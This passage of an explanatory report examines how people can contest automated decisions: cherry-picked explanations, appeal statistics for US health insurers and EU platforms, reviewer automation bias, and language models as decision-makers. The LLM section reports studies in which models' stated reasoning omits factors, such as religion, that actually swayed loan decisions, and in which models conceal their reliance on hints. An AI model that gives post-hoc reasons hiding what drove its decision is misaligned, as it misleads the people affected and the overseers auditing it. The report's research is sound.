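Two other studies provide weaker evidence that explanations can make people accept mistakes. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found, in a game-like experiment, that people tolerated a model's errors more when they saw the process as transparent and participatory. The sample was only moderate in size, and its measure of trust was self-reported. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that a deceptive AI system that explains itself can persuade people more than an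 honest one. But that study was about misinformation, and people may be more sceptical of a decision that costs them money.

### What deployers have been shown to do

The research on cherry-picking shows that deployers could do it, but not how often they do. Hinns and colleagues simulated a deployer, Bordt and colleagues used public datasets, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh used invented cases.

The court cases are evidence of real conduct, but of a cruder kind. Idaho's vague letters about care budgets and Michigan's fraud notices both gave people reasons they could not effectively answer. These cases do not show that officials chose the wording to prevent challenges, and poor design could have had the same result.

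Proving that a deployer deliberately chose a harmless explanation requires seeing the ones it rejected. Outsiders rarely can, so a lack of proven cases would be weak evidence that the practice is rare. The motive makes little difference to the person affected. An applicant who never learns about the three payments wrongly recorded as missed loses the loan whether the city hid them or used its software's default settings.

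### Limiting the deployer's choice

Hinns and colleagues want deployers to fix and disclose the whole procedure, including the model, the explanation method, the ranking rule and the random starting points. They also want regulators to set standards for each field, such as banking, so that companies have less freedom to choose a convenient method. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose, with the same aim, that developers "pre-register" their methods, as scientists do with their experiments.

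This would stop the bank in the five-profile example from switching rules after seeing the results. But a bank could also commit in advance to a reasonable-sounding rule that conceals discrimination. For example, a bank that mentioned only things the applicant can change, as many recourse tools already do, would never have to mention gender. Regulators should therefore test the rule. They could apply it to a model known to discriminate and check whether people who read the explanations notice the discrimination, much as John-Mathews did.

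Another solution is to use models people can interpret directly. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, although they knew of no research that had tested these models in adversarial settings. If the city published its loan formula, the applicant could calculate that four missed payments lowered the score by 12 points, whichever reference group the city preferred.

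Simple models also make some false claims easier to expose. Hinns and colleagues imagine a set of explanations in which an income above €50,000 helps applicants of one gender and hurts those of the other. A formula that just adds up points for income and gender cannot produce this pattern, so a bank that gave these explanations while claiming to use such a formula would contradict itself. But even with a simple formula, the city could still mention only debts when it writes to an applicant who never looks the formula up.

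Huang and Grote would let decision subjects choose the questions themselves. The woman in the bank example could ask about an income of €28,000, first as a woman and then as a man. If the model refused the woman and approved the man, she would know that gender had made the difference. If the number of questions is limited, they suggest that people could either test their most plausible suspicion first or spread their questions across different kinds of features.

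Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, want researchers to move away from tools for exploring a model in real time, because users as well as companies can search through the explanations until they find one they like. This is a good objection to letting a company use such tools to justify itself. It is a weaker objection to letting an applicant use them to look for a mistake, since an explanation that looked suspicious would only oblige someone to review the decision.

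Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the deployer's explanations altogether. The examiner could run the model on independently chosen data and compare, for example, how often it approves men and women. This is good advice for regulators, but a single applicant rarely has the data or skills to follow it. Both approaches also require the deployer to answer with the model that made the decision, not a cleaner version prepared for inspection.

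Recorded inputs are harder to present selectively than explanations, because each applicant has only one file. A city can choose which true explanation to give, but if it left the missed payments out of the applicant's copy, it would be giving them a false record. This is another reason to send people their recorded data by default.

### Advice and appeals can deflect too

Recourse advice raises the same problem, because the deployer decides which of many possible changes to recommend. People can also lose money by acting on incomplete information. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with car insurance in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*. Suppose an insurer gives a customer a simplified account of its pricing that suggests a $200 tracking device would cut the premium by $300. Under the real model, the device would cut it by only $100. The customer buys the device expecting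 to gain $100 and loses $100 instead.

Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified account can lead people into such losses whenever it overstates what they would gain from a change. They show that popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, do not guard against this. A recommendation that states the true result of a specific change is safer. If the insurer had told the customer exactly what the new premium would be, the customer would have kept the $200. The proof assumes that people either follow the recommendation or do nothing.

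But "safe" here means only that people end up no worse off than if they had done nothing. The city's advice to pay off $2,000 of debt would count as safe if the loan was worth more to the applicant than the effort of repaying. The applicant could still have got the same loan without paying anything, by getting the city to correct its file.

Like explanations, appeals can be used to avoid giving a remedy. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) summarises research showing that people see a procedure as fairer if they have a legitimate way to contest the result, which can affect whether they accept it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study that found that contestability increased perceived fairness but found no evidence that human oversight did. A deployer could therefore benefit from offering an appeal even if it never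 intends to change a decision.

Sarah Myers West surveyed social media users about how platforms handle content removal. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), 230 of them had appealed and run into difficulties. Some reported that the platform had told them they could appeal but not how. Others never received a reply or could not reach a human. Another 245 had not appealed, and some said they did not know how to or did not expect an answer.

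A sham appeal can be worse than none, because someone who is waiting for a reply may miss the deadline for going to court, while someone who knows they have no appeal may go to a lawyer, a regulator or a journalist. A regulator can't tell from reversal rates alone whether an appeal is genuine, because a low rate could mean that most of the decisions were right. It could find out by submitting test cases with known errors and counting how many the deployer corrects.

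## Do appeals reach the people who were wronged?

Even a genuine appeal process corrects mistakes only for the people who use it. Suppose a deployer refuses 100,000 people and 10,000 of those refusals are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of them win, the deployer corrects 400 errors:

10,000 × 5% × 80% = 400, or 4% of the wrong refusals

The other 9,600 people are left with a wrong decision. Better reviewers would not help much, because the deployer would correct only 500 errors even if all these appeals succeeded. If twice as many people appealed and the same share won, it would correct 800.

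### What a high success rate can mean

Suppose that 100 people whom the deployer refused correctly also appeal, and all of them lose. The deployer has then received 600 appeals, of which 400 (67%) succeeded. A second, more careful deployer also refuses 100,000 people but is wrong about only 1,000 of them. Half of those 1,000 appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. Another 100 people, whom this deployer refused correctly, appeal and lose.

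| | First deployer | Second deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 600 | 600 |
| Successful appeals | 400 (67%) | 400 (67%) |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 4% | 40% |

The two appeal records are identical, although the first deployer made ten times as many mistakes. To tell the deployers apart, someone would have to check refusals that nobody appealed. The success rate also depends on the denominator, as it did in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The first deployer's 400 successful appeals are 67% of its appeals but 0.4% of its refusals.

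Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that no one had appealed and reversed about 70% of them, while judges had rejected 92% of those that people did appeal. The people who appealed had somewhat stronger cases, but most of those who didn't had been wronged too.

The share of errors corrected may understate what appeals achieve, because people with more to lose have more reason to appeal. If the 400 successful appellants had each lost $5,000 and the other 9,600 people $500, appeals would correct 4% of the errors but recover 29% of the money. However, illness and poverty can make a refusal more harmful and also make it harder to appeal, in which case appeals would recover less than 4% of the money.

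### Health insurance in the United States

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. The latest full figures are for 2024 and appear in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF.

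- Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total.
- Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, or about 470,000.
- Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that people appealed, or about 380,000.

Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals on appeal and upheld about 2%. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, so on these figures alone the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 9% to 98%. Even the 9% is uncertain because, as KFF points out, some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied only on appeal, and the insurer may then have been right to refuse at first.

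Insurers also differ widely. People appealed only 1.6% of refusals by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 51% of those appeals succeeded. At Centene, 95.5% of appeals succeeded.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals succeeded in 2025. The figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not show that the rate fell. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals, which is needed to calculate the share of refusals reversed on appeal.

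None of these figures shows how many refusals involved AI. KFF thinks the typical response time of about one day partly reflects the growing use of AI and electronic systems, but the data do not separate automated decisions from others.

The closest link to a particular algorithm is through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles requests for several insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Across 19 insurers, people appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of the appeals. For naviHealth's refusals, the success rate was 97%. Rates were much lower for other kinds of care after a hospital stay. According to AHA, the US hospitals' association, insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals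 for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals.

NaviHealth's nH Predict algorithm projects how many days of care a patient will need. The inspector general's figures are about whether patients could be admitted at all, so the 97% is not an error rate for nH Predict.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth alleges that the company used nH Predict to override doctors and deny older patients care. It also alleges that the model "has a 90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. DistilINFO, a health news site, describes the 90% as the share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed. If that is correct, the complaint presents the success rate of appeals as the model's overall error rate, and the true error rate could be far lower.

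UnitedHealth Group denies both allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that the company has called the tool merely "a guide". The same article describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents may help show how often staff departed from the projections.

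UnitedHealth also asked the court to dismiss the case because the patients had not completed their appeals. Courts often require people to finish an appeal process before they sue, which gives the deployer a chance to correct its own mistakes. But under this rule, someone who is too ill to finish an appeal may also be unable to sue. Gene Lokken, one of the patients, was covered by a UnitedHealth plan when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth Group accepts that people appealed on his behalf and that his care after the refusal was still not covered. Lokken has since died, and his estate is continuing the case.

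### Social media platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people complain to a platform about its moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account. They can also take the dispute to an independent body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), people have made 165 million complaints to platforms since the law took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of the decisions people challenged.

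Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* added up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many succeeded.

To estimate what share of decisions people dispute, we need to know how many the platforms made, and the records conflict. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the platforms' reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, but the database contained only 169 million. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints, equal to 6% of the first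 figure or 9% of the second. These percentages are rough because people can also complain that a platform has left a harmful post online.

Appeals can still cast doubt on a deployer's own accuracy claims. TikTok reports a precision of 97.6% for its moderation systems, so 2.4% of the items they flag do not break the rules. If that error rate applied to all 259 million actions, about 6.2 million would be mistakes, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Either TikTok made more mistakes than its precision figure suggests, or many of the reversals involved other kinds of decision.

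Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. In the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, platforms label 43% of their decisions as fully automated, but their labels are not always credible. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their decisions as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation elsewhere. X labelled almost all of its decisions as manual, although it made them almost instantly. The complaint totals do not separate automated decisions from human ones, so they cannot show which kind is more often wrong.

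Very few people go on to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but much of this may be because platforms did not take part. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, shows how that can happen. The centre made the following decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

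| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

Users won 59% of the cases that the centre could review. The figure is 88% if default decisions count as wins. Missing content was most common in disputes from people who had lost their accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but received the content it needed in fewer than 150, and it agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of those.

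Winning does not guarantee a remedy either, because the decisions of these bodies are not binding. Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, another of the bodies, wrote *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* with colleagues and staff of a company that sells moderation software. The paper reports that 69% of the people who brought cases against TikTok to User Rights got what they wanted, compared with less than 7% of those who brought cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The calculation at the start of this section therefore needs another factor, the share of successful appeals that the deployer acts on. If the deployer acted on only half of them, it would correct 200 errors instead of 400.

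### Who appeals, and what stops the others

Few people use the EU's dispute bodies, possibly because many don't know that they exist. Appeals Centre Europe said in an earlier report that people's awareness of their right to use these bodies depends partly on how prominently each platform tells them about it. Cost cannot be the main reason, since submitting a case to Appeals Centre Europe is free.

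People who know they can appeal may still bring the wrong kind of case or miss a deadline. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, accepts a dispute over a removed post or a suspended account only if the platform acted in the past six months. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received. It made about half of those rejections because the dispute fell outside the law's scope.

The appeal form can be an obstacle. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported the European Commission's preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let people add explanations or evidence to an appeal. With such a form, the applicant in the invented loan scheme could ask the city to look again but could not show that three of the missed payments belonged to someone else.

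Appeals also take time, 65 days on average at Appeals Centre Europe. That may be tolerable for someone whose post was deleted, but not for a patient who has to leave hospital this week. The patient may pay for care or go without it before anyone decides the appeal.

Some people may be afraid to complain. Platforms suspended users 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025 for making clearly unfounded complaints, and Maynard found that YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of these suspensions. Platforms need some defence against spam, but a person who is unsure of the rules might not complain for fear of being suspended. The figures do not show how many honest users this deters. People who depend on the agency they would be challenging, such as the families under investigation in Allegheny County, have more to lose.

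In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues studied how people pursue claims to land in rural India and to affordable housing in US cities. They found serious barriers to using rights that people already had on paper. Many relied on long-term help from intermediaries such as lawyers and charity workers, who did far more than fill in forms. Karusala and colleagues call this "accompaniment", a term from global health. They argue that whoever runs a decision system should take on more of this burden, by preventing wrongful refusals and making those that still occur easier to contest.

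Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that an algorithm had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The city of Amsterdam had designed such a system but not used it. The participants wanted information to help them understand the decision and act on it, and to discuss it with officials and outside advisers. They also hoped for support from the city and from others in the same position, and wanted to know who in the administration was responsible for what. Someone who had just lost a benefit would probably need at least as much help as these participants, who had homes to let and faced an imaginary accusation.

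Both studies suggest that a clearer letter will not be enough for many people. Medicare Advantage makes appealing easier in two ways. Doctors can appeal for their patients, and if the insurer confirms its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A social media user whose complaint fails has to find an independent body and start again.

### Can reviewers recognise a machine's mistakes?

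A person who does appeal needs a reviewer who can tell when the system was wrong. Experiments show that people often follow incorrect advice from a computer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans. The table shows how often the radiologists classified scans correctly.

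| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If appeal reviewers recognised only 20% of errors, the deployer in the opening calculation would correct 100 wrong refusals instead of 400. Reviewers ought to do better than that, because they know that someone disputes the result and may have new evidence from the appeal, whereas the radiologists had no particular reason to doubt any one suggestion.

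Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County during a period when a technical fault produced some incorrect risk scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families to compare with the score.

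People do not always trust a machine more than a person. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, in which participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, since a reviewer who defers to a colleague can miss a mistake just as easily.

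One possible remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the system's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at recognising its mistakes.

It is harder to say whether outside reviewers do better than the deployer's own staff. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases it could review, while platforms reverse about 30% of the decisions that users challenge through internal complaints. But the two rates are not directly comparable, because people who go to an outside body may have unusually strong cases. A fair test would give the same random sample of cases to both kinds of reviewer.

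Outside review may also improve the deployer's own review of its decisions. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may look more closely at appeals because an independent reviewer will see every refusal they uphold. Appeals to these insurers succeeded 67% of the time in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans in the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review. However, UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed refusals in its Medicaid plans without automatic outside review, so other differences between insurers and markets must matter too.

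### Feeling fairly treated

Deployers can also judge an appeal process by asking people whether it seems fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested what affects the answer by showing 267 people a loan decision and varying the stakes and whether the decision came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it.

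Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both contributed to how fair people found the decision overall. Human oversight had no detectable effect, although it may still catch errors. In their comments, participants wanted human involvement but also a quick decision, and wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances but also to treat everyone consistently.

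These findings can help a deployer design a process that people are willing to use. But people can consider a right to appeal fair without knowing how often it corrects mistakes, so a high fairness rating doesn't show that the process protects them. The two deployers in the table at the start of this section could describe their appeals in the same words and receive the same fairness rating, though one corrects 40% of its wrong refusals and the other 4%.

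## When a language model decides, gives the reasons or hears the appeal

Most research on recourse assumes a table of features, a score and a threshold. A large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can make decisions without any of these. Suppose the city in the invented loan scheme drops its formula and instructs such a model to approve or refuse each loan, and explain why, based on the applicant's letter, bank statements and payment history. Applicants would get a fluent explanation that refers to their own circumstances. The model could also consider things the formula left out, such as ten years of rent paid on time. But nobody could check the decision by hand, and the reasons would come from the same system that made it.

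### Do the reasons match the decision?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions. For the loan task, they used 2,500 synthetic applications. They made two versions of each that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, then compared the decisions and checked whether the reasoning cited that difference.

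In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the refusal, but said in the approval that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a reason for either decision.

One pair proves little, because a model can also give different answers to identical files. But over many pairs, random differences should favour each side about equally. Across all the pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 approvals. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

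The table shows the hidden factors in the loan decisions.

| What raised the chance of approval | Models affected | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| A formal writing style | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Belonging to a minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

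Developers have since replaced all seven models with newer ones. Some altered applications may also have differed in more than the intended way, although the researchers discarded for this reason 42% of the factors they had planned to test. And an unmentioned factor is not necessarily improper.

The study could also miss a factor that affected a model's decisions if the model regularly dismissed it as irrelevant, because the study counted such dismissals as mentions. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, often dismissed applicants' backgrounds as "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

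Each letter in the religion example is convincing by itself, and an applicant sees only one. Nobody at the city would have to cherry-pick an explanation, because the model would produce a convenient one without being told to.

Another common test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Still, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that found these models substantially more faithful than models without such training, and notes that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

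*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases, the model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Researchers can check for this by asking for the answer without any reasoning, or by inserting a mistake into the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists both tests. An ordinary loan refusal may not take much reasoning, so the reasons in the letter could easily have been written after the model had settled on refusing.

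Human officials can also be wrong about their own motives. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but slightly favoured women when choosing between candidates, much as people did. A model is easier to test than an official because an auditor can run it on thousands of altered files.

The same idea works for a single letter. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. If the city's letter gave four missed payments as the reason for refusal, the applicant could ask the city to run the model again with only one. A second refusal would show that the letter was incomplete, though the four missed payments might still have been one of two reasons that were each enough for refusal. *Position*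 suggests training models to pass this test.

A reviewer should also compare the reasons with the file. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audited language models that screen job applicants and found that the decision and the stated reasons could change independently when someone pressed for a different result. In one example, the model switched to finding that a candidate did not meet the requirements, but the evidence it cited still showed that they did.

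### Different answers to the same file

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different results. A small change in wording can also change the result.

In simple tasks, the variation can be small. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had Llama 3.3 70B predict from people's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Across 50 versions of the instructions, the predictions were stable except for people close to the dividing line. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated questions 20 times and measured an average consistency of 99.65% for Gemma-3, though other models varied more. These results may not apply to real case files, which are longer and messier.

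*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) comes closer to real decisions by testing how language models resolve consumer complaints when the facts stay the same but the apparent type of writer changes. To separate prejudice from noise, the researchers also repeated runs, reordered the possible answers and paraphrased complaints without changing the apparent writer. In one system, the type of writer explained only an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Most of the rest came from the wording of the paraphrase, which model wrote it, the order of the answers and random variation.

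Someone whose complaint failed while a neighbour's succeeded might suspect prejudice against the way they write, when the cause was the order in which the model was given the options. An audit that compares one decision per group cannot separate these two causes. A discrimination claim needs evidence that a factor shifts decisions across many files, while a claim of arbitrary treatment may need only evidence that one person's file gets different answers.

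Suppose the city runs an applicant's file through the model 20 times, and the model refuses the application 12 times and approves it eight times. As with predictive multiplicity, the split does not show which answer is right. But the city cannot object that the approvals came from a less accurate model, because the same model produced both answers. If the city were stopping an existing benefit, the recipient could argue that the method was too unreliable to justify stopping it, as the Idaho participants did about their budget formula.

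The city could remove the randomness so that the same file always got the same answer. The applicant would no longer see the inconsistency, but slightly rewording a sentence in their letter might still reverse the result. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead proposes training models to give the same answer to differently worded requests.

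Letting people try again would be unfair. With a 40% chance of approval on each independent run, someone who applied three times would have a 78% chance of getting the loan (1 − 0.6³), while someone who accepted the first refusal would get nothing. It would be better to run every file several times and send those with mixed results to a person. This would catch borderline cases, but not errors in the file, which every run would share.

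### What should the applicant change?

Recourse tools search a list of features for the easiest change that would lead to approval. A letter and a stack of bank statements contain no such list, and the easiest change may be one of style. If a formal tone makes approval more likely, the city's best advice might be to rewrite the letter, even though that would not make the applicant any more able to repay.

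The city could ask the model what the applicant should change, but Mayne and colleagues found that models are bad at answering this. They gave seven models prediction tasks with only two to four features, so they could run each model on every combination of feature values and see where its answer changed. They then asked the models how to change a case to get the opposite prediction, and tested the suggestions in a new session.

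On the income task, 97% of the suggestions worked, but they usually changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to change a house so that it was worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its suggestions were the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the suggestions on the income task worked. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest change about 15% of the time.

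An applicant could therefore be told to double their income when an extra $400 a month would be enough, or could pay off some debt as suggested and be refused again. The city could avoid the second problem by running the model on each suggestion before sending it. It would still have to decide which changes were realistic for the applicant, and a reworded letter could change the result.

*Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to adapt recourse to language models, let people change a chatbot's filter threshold instead of having to change something about themselves. Filters that block offensive replies often misjudge the language of marginalised groups and may, for example, block an answer about queer theory. In this system, the filter scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be offensive. The chatbot showed replies below 0.35 and blocked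 those of 0.7 or more. For anything in between, users could choose to see the reply and to allow similar language in future.

They tested this on 30 volunteers from Google DeepMind and excluded three who failed an attention check. The filter intervened 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 times when users had no choice, and the average usability score rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100. However, participants found it hard to use the mechanism to modify the chatbot's replies.

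This works for a chatbot because the user who lowers the threshold is the one who sees the reply. A lender cannot let applicants set their own threshold, because the lender loses money if they default. The city could restore ordinary recourse by using the language model only to extract income, debts and missed payments from the documents, then applying the published formula to those figures. Applicants could then check the extracted figures, but the city would again ignore the ten years of rent.

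### Appeals written with AI

Language models can also help people challenge a decision. People with US marketplace health insurance appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*. Claimable, a company founded in 2024, uses AI to write appeals for about $50 each. Co-founder Warris Bokhari put its success rate at 80% in an interview with TIME (2026) and at 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*.

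These rates do not show that the letters work better than others, because success depends heavily on the type of case and Claimable covers only certain conditions. In 2023, insurers reversed 44% of appealed denials in marketplace plans but nearly 82% in Medicare Advantage. The service could be useful even if its letters were only average, because most people with a denied claim never appeal.

Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, writes appeals for free and sends copies to state regulators to alert them to patterns of denials, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. This could help people who never appeal, if the regulators act. PYMNTS also reports that Claimable has been negotiating with drugmakers and hospitals to appeal on their behalf. Drugmakers and hospitals could pay for many more appeals, but they also profit when an insurer approves what they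 sell, whether or not the patient needs it.

General chatbots can mislead people about their rights. In Open Data Institute tests described in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, one model generated the false claim that someone who received other benefits for an orphaned child in their care could not claim Guardian's Allowance. A carer who believed this might never apply, and so would have no decision to appeal.

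### More appeals than anyone can read

British courts and tribunals are receiving many more cases. Employment tribunal claims rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Applications for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, reached 2,630 in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025 (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026, *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*). The judge in charge of the court that hears these applications suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims.

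He may be right, but nobody has measured it. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, warn that it is unclear whether, where or how far AI is responsible for rising caseloads. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise in complaints over three years, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed a surge on AI.

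A rise in claims can be good news. Lord Briggs (2026), a UK Supreme Court judge, notes that the cost of lawyers has long shut people out of small and moderate claims. But mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) points out that an overwhelmed system may slow down, collapse or ration access, so everyone may end up worse off even if each person benefits from the help. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2026), the High Court has similarly said that litigants who misuse AI place demands on judges and staff that reduce other people's access to the court.

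Appeals can also become longer. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes a rise in the number of requests from a rise in their complexity, and notes that limiting how many requests each person may send would do little about complexity.

Immigration judges face forged evidence as well. Rose (2026), in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*, reports that the UK's Upper Tribunal had seen false bank statements, residence cards and birth certificates that looked authentic. Often the Home Office could not check the documents because it had never received them. The tribunal added that AI could really help people without lawyers, and that suspected use of it is not in itself a sign of fraud.

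Forgeries harm honest applicants too. The loan applicant might send a letter from the lender to prove that three missed payments belonged to someone else. If anyone can forge such a letter in seconds, the city has to contact the lender before relying on it.

### AI on the deployer's side

Deployers can use AI to answer these appeals. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, cite a 2024 survey of large US health insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for deciding claims. They think AI could approve straightforward requests faster, help doctors draft appeals and help insurers write clearer reasons for denials. It could also make denials cheaper to issue. A tool that learns from an insurer's past denials may treat them as correct, including those that patients never appealed. Mello and colleagues stress that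 there is little concrete evidence of how well these tools work.

Many insurers must have a medical professional review each denial, but the reviewer may see only an AI-written summary of the file. If the summary leaves out a relevant symptom, even a conscientious reviewer may uphold the denial. Mello and colleagues therefore recommend that professionals assess complex requests without such a summary.

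A second model may not be an independent reviewer either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewing model is wrong about 10% of all files. It would catch 90% of the first model's mistakes if the two models' errors were unrelated, but it might catch only 40% if they misread the same kinds of file.

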